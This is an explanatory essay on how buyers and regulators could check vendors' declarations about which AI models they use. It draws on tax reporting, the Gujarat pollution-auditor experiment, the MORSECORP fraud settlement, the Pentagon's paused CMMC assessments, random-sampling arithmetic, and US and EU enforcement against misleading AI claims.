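Tax returns are the largest test of how accurately people declare facts that somebody else also reports. American employers tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) what they paid each worker, but nobody sends a similar report when a householder pays a plumber in cash. According to IRS estimates for 2014 to 2016, published in GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), taxpayers misreported about 1% of their income where others reported most of it to the IRS, and about 55% where others reported little or none.

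This was not an experiment, and the two groups differ in other ways. Employers also withhold tax from wages, which raises compliance further, according to the IRS (2023). A plumber has to work out expenses as well as income and can make more honest mistakes. In random audits of returns for 2014 and 2015, examiners found that 65% of sole proprietors, people who run a business on their own, had reported too little, by about $13,500 on average. Another 7.5% had reported too much, by about $3,500. Few people overpay tax on purpose, so some of the errors were honest. But careless arithmetic should lead to both kinds of error about equally often, and nearly nine times as many people reported too little as reported too much.

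A company that hosts AI models could report which ones its customers use, much as employers report wages to the IRS. When Cursor ran Kimi through Fireworks AI, Fireworks knew which model Cursor was using. A buyer could require each vendor to let its hosts confirm directly to the buyer which models the vendor's account had used. Hosts usually charge by model, so most already have the records. They would have no record of a model that a vendor downloads and runs on its own machines, just as the IRS gets no report of cash paid to a plumber.

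Even trained tax examiners miss a lot. The IRS compares its examiners' results to estimate what its best examiner would have found on every return, which raises the estimated tax lost each year to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. GAO criticized the IRS for not studying why examiners miss so much, and IRS officials don't know whether the method overstates or understates the true figure. If the higher estimate is roughly right, professionals with bank records and decades of practice find about half of the underreported tax. An inspector looking for an undeclared AI model would probably do worse.

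### The auditors of Gujarat

Inspectors also have to report honestly what they find. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire private auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to test whether different incentives would make the auditors more truthful (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

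The rules allowed the regulator to strike off auditors that filed false reports and barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory would cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. At those prices, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

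The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and moved a randomly chosen half of them to a new system:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None required | An unannounced second team repeats 20% of readings |
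| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor matched the second team |

The second team came from engineering colleges that could never compete for these audits. Half of its visits took place within ten days of the original reading.

Near the end, the researchers also sent teams to plants in the old system. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to make such false reports, a rate of about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

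About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Accurate reports would have had less effect without the threat of these penalties.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say which one mattered most. They could also check an audit by sending a second team to measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. AI inspectors often can't repeat a measurement this way, because a programmer's undeclared use of a model may leave nothing to measure. The findings apply best to audits with a repeatable result, such as New York's bias audits, where another auditor can recalculate the ratios. Employers there still choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's plants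 did.

### MORSECORP and the False Claims Act

Defense cybersecurity is the closest case in government buying, because contractors scored themselves and the Pentagon accepted the scores. In January 2021, MORSECORP reported a score of 104, but a consultant put the true figure at −142. The company admitted to the wrong score and to other failures, according to the Justice Department. From 2018 to 2022 it let another company host its email without making sure that the host met federal security standards. It had no consolidated security plan for its systems until the month it filed its score. Until February 2023 it lacked some of the required protections, and some of those gaps could have let an intruder take defense information.

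A lawsuit, not a Pentagon inspection, brought this to light. Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, sued the company and its chief executive in January 2023, according to the law firm Foley (2025). That was six months after the consultant delivered the lower score.

Berich sued under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The whistleblower files a sealed complaint, and the government investigates and decides whether to join the case. A successful whistleblower receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented Berich. Berich received $851,000, or 18.5%.

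If the government's loss in the earlier example equals the vendor's $2 million gain, a vendor charged triple damages repays the $2 million and pays $4 million more. Lying is then profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below one in three. If the vendor can settle for double the loss, that threshold rises to one in two.

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), the case was the first False Claims Act settlement over a contractor's failure to correct its own score after an outsider gave it a lower one. It was also the ninth settlement under a Justice Department initiative against cybersecurity fraud that began in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The two largest earlier settlements under the initiative were $11 million each.

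Nine settlements in about three and a half years is very few if many contractors overstate their security. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation of the standard. Ten companies can't represent an industry, and a contractor can violate the standard without lying about its score. Still, a contractor that read both figures would put its chance of being caught well below one in three.

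The Act protects only government money. A clinic that bought the booking program with its own funds would have to sue the company for breach of contract, and an employee who warned the clinic would not receive a share of any federal recovery.

### Outside assessment, planned and suspended

The Pentagon responded to unreliable scores with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information have had to meet NIST's security standard since 2017, but for eight years the government largely took their word for it. CMMC kept the same standard and added an outside assessor, who would read a company's policies and technical records, interview its staff and test some of its protections. A certificate would usually last three years.

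| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 2025 | Self-assessment as a contract condition | In force |
| II | November 2026 | Outside assessment for many holders of sensitive information | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government-led assessment for the highest-priority programs | On hold |
| IV | November 2028 | All covered contracts | On hold |

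The department suspended Phase II on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due, and set up a task force to review the program. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, cited "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses in a statement carried by Air University, the Air Force's education arm. The department still requires self-assessments and conducts some assessments itself, according to the DoD CIO website.

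The cost estimates count different things. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) put the total cost at up to $593,800. Its estimate for a company that assesses itself is $388,600, according to the law firm Troutman (2026), so about two-thirds of the larger figure would remain without an outside assessor. Much of that is the cost of security that contracts have required since 2017, and CSIS notes that some critics confuse it with the cost of assessment.

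The program also had too few assessors. By late 2025 it had 92 approved organizations and 633 certified assessors, and GAO warned that the Pentagon had not shown they could meet demand. Waivers would have filled the gap, but GAO thought relying on them would defeat the program's purpose.

Davies has also argued that CMMC depends too much on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). A three-year certificate is weak evidence of compliance in its third year, but a self-assessed score has the same weakness, as in MORSECORP's case.

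By September the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its questions about reform, and over half supported the pause. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, disagreed, writing in August that this was no time to loosen the standard (Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*). In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was apparently still in place in early December.

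Contractors' self-assessed scores have reached a record high, but contractors doubt that their own scores are right, Poireault (2026) reported in August in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, found the same pattern in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell security services to contractors and gain from such worries. But without outside assessments, the Pentagon can't tell whether security has improved or contractors are scoring themselves more generously.

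### Fifty-nine random checks

The Pentagon could learn a lot from the few assessments it still carries out if it chose the companies at random. Suppose an agency holds thousands of declarations and 5% of them are false. The chance that 59 randomly chosen declarations are all true would be about 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. So if inspectors check 59 and find all of them true, the agency can rule out a false rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

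| False rate to rule out | Random checks needed, all found true |
|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 |
| Above 5% | 59 |
| Above 2% | 149 |
| Above 1% | 299 |

The number hardly depends on how many declarations the agency holds. Fifty-nine is enough for 2,000 vendors or 200,000.

If one of the 59 declarations is found to be false, the agency can rule out only rates above about 8%. It would have needed 93 checks with a single failure to keep the 5% limit. If inspectors find only half of the false declarations they check, 59 clean results rule out only rates above 10%, and the agency needs 119 to get back to 5%. Missed false declarations are the more serious problem for declarations of "none", because a search can miss the AI entirely.

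Inspecting the most suspicious vendors is a better way to find false declarations than inspecting vendors at random, but it can't measure how common they are. If an agency inspects the 59 vendors that worry it most and finds 20 false declarations, the rate among the rest could be 30% or zero. If it finds none, it may be wrong about which vendors to suspect.

An agency can focus on risky vendors and still estimate the overall rate of false declarations if it gives every vendor some chance of a visit and risky vendors a higher one. Suppose it has 100 high-risk vendors and 900 low-risk ones. It visits 40 of the high-risk vendors and finds ten false declarations (25%), then visits 60 of the low-risk vendors and finds three (5%). Applied to each group, those rates imply 25 false declarations among the 100 and 45 among the 900, or 7% overall. Without this weighting, 13 failures in 100 visits would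 have suggested 13%. The IRS similarly samples tax returns from separate groups for research, though it has cut the sample from 45,000 returns in 2001 to about 4,000 a year.

Random visits also deter lying if they continue for long enough. If every visit to a lying vendor finds the lie, an agency that checks 59 of 1,000 vendors each year has a 5.9% chance of catching a given liar in any one year and about a 26% chance over a five-year contract. That is just above the 25% at which the $2 million lie stops being profitable.

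### Fines and cases about AI

Under the EU AI Act, a company that gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Developers of general-purpose models risk up to €15 million or 3% if they mislead the European Commission. These fines apply only to information a regulator has requested, so they do not cover a false answer on a buyer's form. Most makers of high-risk systems will also assess their own compliance with the act.

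American agencies have relied on older laws against misleading investors and customers. Four of their cases give an idea of the results:

| Company | What it claimed | What the agency alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advisers (SEC, 2024) | They used AI in ways that set them apart | They did not have the AI they described | $400,000 between them |
| DoNotPay (Federal Trade Commission, 2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had never tested this | $193,000 |
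| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its own AI took drive-through orders | Early units ran on another company's technology | No fine |
| Workado (Federal Trade Commission, 2025) | Its AI detector was 98% accurate | An independent test found 53% on general text | An order to stop, with no fine |

All of these companies overstated their AI rather than hiding it. Investors and customers who pay for AI that doesn't work have a reason to complain, and an agency can test the product. But a department that receives a good report from a consultancy has no reason to complain, and may never learn that an undeclared assistant wrote the summary. The Presto case comes closest to Cursor's omission of Kimi, since both companies presented another firm's technology as their own. The largest fine in the table is a small fraction of the $6 million in the earlier example, and often the worst a vendor could expect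 from such a case is an order not to do it again.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, forbids large developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about whether they follow their own published safety plans. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, but unlike the False Claims Act, it doesn't give them a share of the fine.

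### Who would check an AI declaration

Several kinds of organization already examine AI companies, but few test the statements that buyers collect. METR, a nonprofit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute measure what advanced models can do, on terms they negotiate with the developers. Their work could expose a developer that understated a model's abilities, but it would not show whether a subcontractor used Claude or which patients consented to be included in a dataset.

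Private certifiers offer audits against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. A certificate means an auditor found that the company has suitable procedures and follows them. The booking company would choose and pay its certifier, and it could earn a certificate and still name the wrong base model in its AI bill of materials.

Insiders may be the best source of evidence. A vendor can hide a model's origin from every outside test, but the engineers who trained it know which weights they started from. In an invented example, 12 engineers know that a declaration is false, and each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 31%, enough that the $2 million lie would lose money on average. If only two people know, the chance is about 6%. The real figures would be lower where colleagues share the same loyalties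 and fears, but a false declaration will usually be harder to hide in a large company than in a small one.

Rewards make insiders more likely to report, and a company can't take the reward away by firing them. Berich's case suggests that rank matters too. As head of security he could understand the consultant's report, while a junior programmer might never have heard of it. A declaration that names the person who prepared it and the records they used would give more insiders specific claims to dispute.

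### Cost, secrecy and the auditor's fee

Small firms object to the cost, and under CMMC they have a strong case. A new bidder may have to pay for security, documents and an assessment before it wins a contract, while an established rival has already paid. An agency can avoid most of this burden by assessing only a random sample of vendors, after they win contracts. If it had 1,000 contractors, assessing all of them at the Pentagon's figure of $102,000 each would cost $102 million. Assessing 59 would cost about $6 million, which the agency could pay itself. It could then estimate how many declarations are false, but would not know which of the 941 unassessed contractors had made false ones.

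Public money can also help with the underlying costs. CSIS suggests ten-year federal loans for small contractors, and Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that cover CMMC work. An AI declaration should be cheaper to check than a company's whole network, because the assessor mostly needs invoices, usage logs and an hour with the programmers.

Vendors also fear that audits will expose their trade secrets. A vendor could open its training run to an auditor, as smelters do with their purchase records, and the auditor would tell the buyer only whether the declared base model matches the one used. That check requires the starting file and the training log, but not the dataset. Questions about consent or copyright are harder because somebody has to read the data. The buyer then has to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't inspect. A second auditor is therefore more useful,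 but is also one more person who could leak the vendor's secrets.

The best-supported objection to audits is that the audited company pays the auditor. Contractors would have hired and paid their own CMMC assessors, and most AI audits work the same way. A procurement agency could instead pay auditors from a common pool and assign them at random, as in Gujarat, funding the pool with a small charge on each contract. Vendors could then no longer choose an auditor who knows their systems, and because there are so few AI auditors, some would be assigned one who also advises a competitor.

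Duflo and colleagues warn against relying on any one of the reforms. They argue that without repeat measurements, a plant could undo the effect of a better fee by paying the auditor on the side. But an agency short of money would be tempted to keep the random assignment and drop the repeat measurements, which cost more and embarrass auditors it has already approved.
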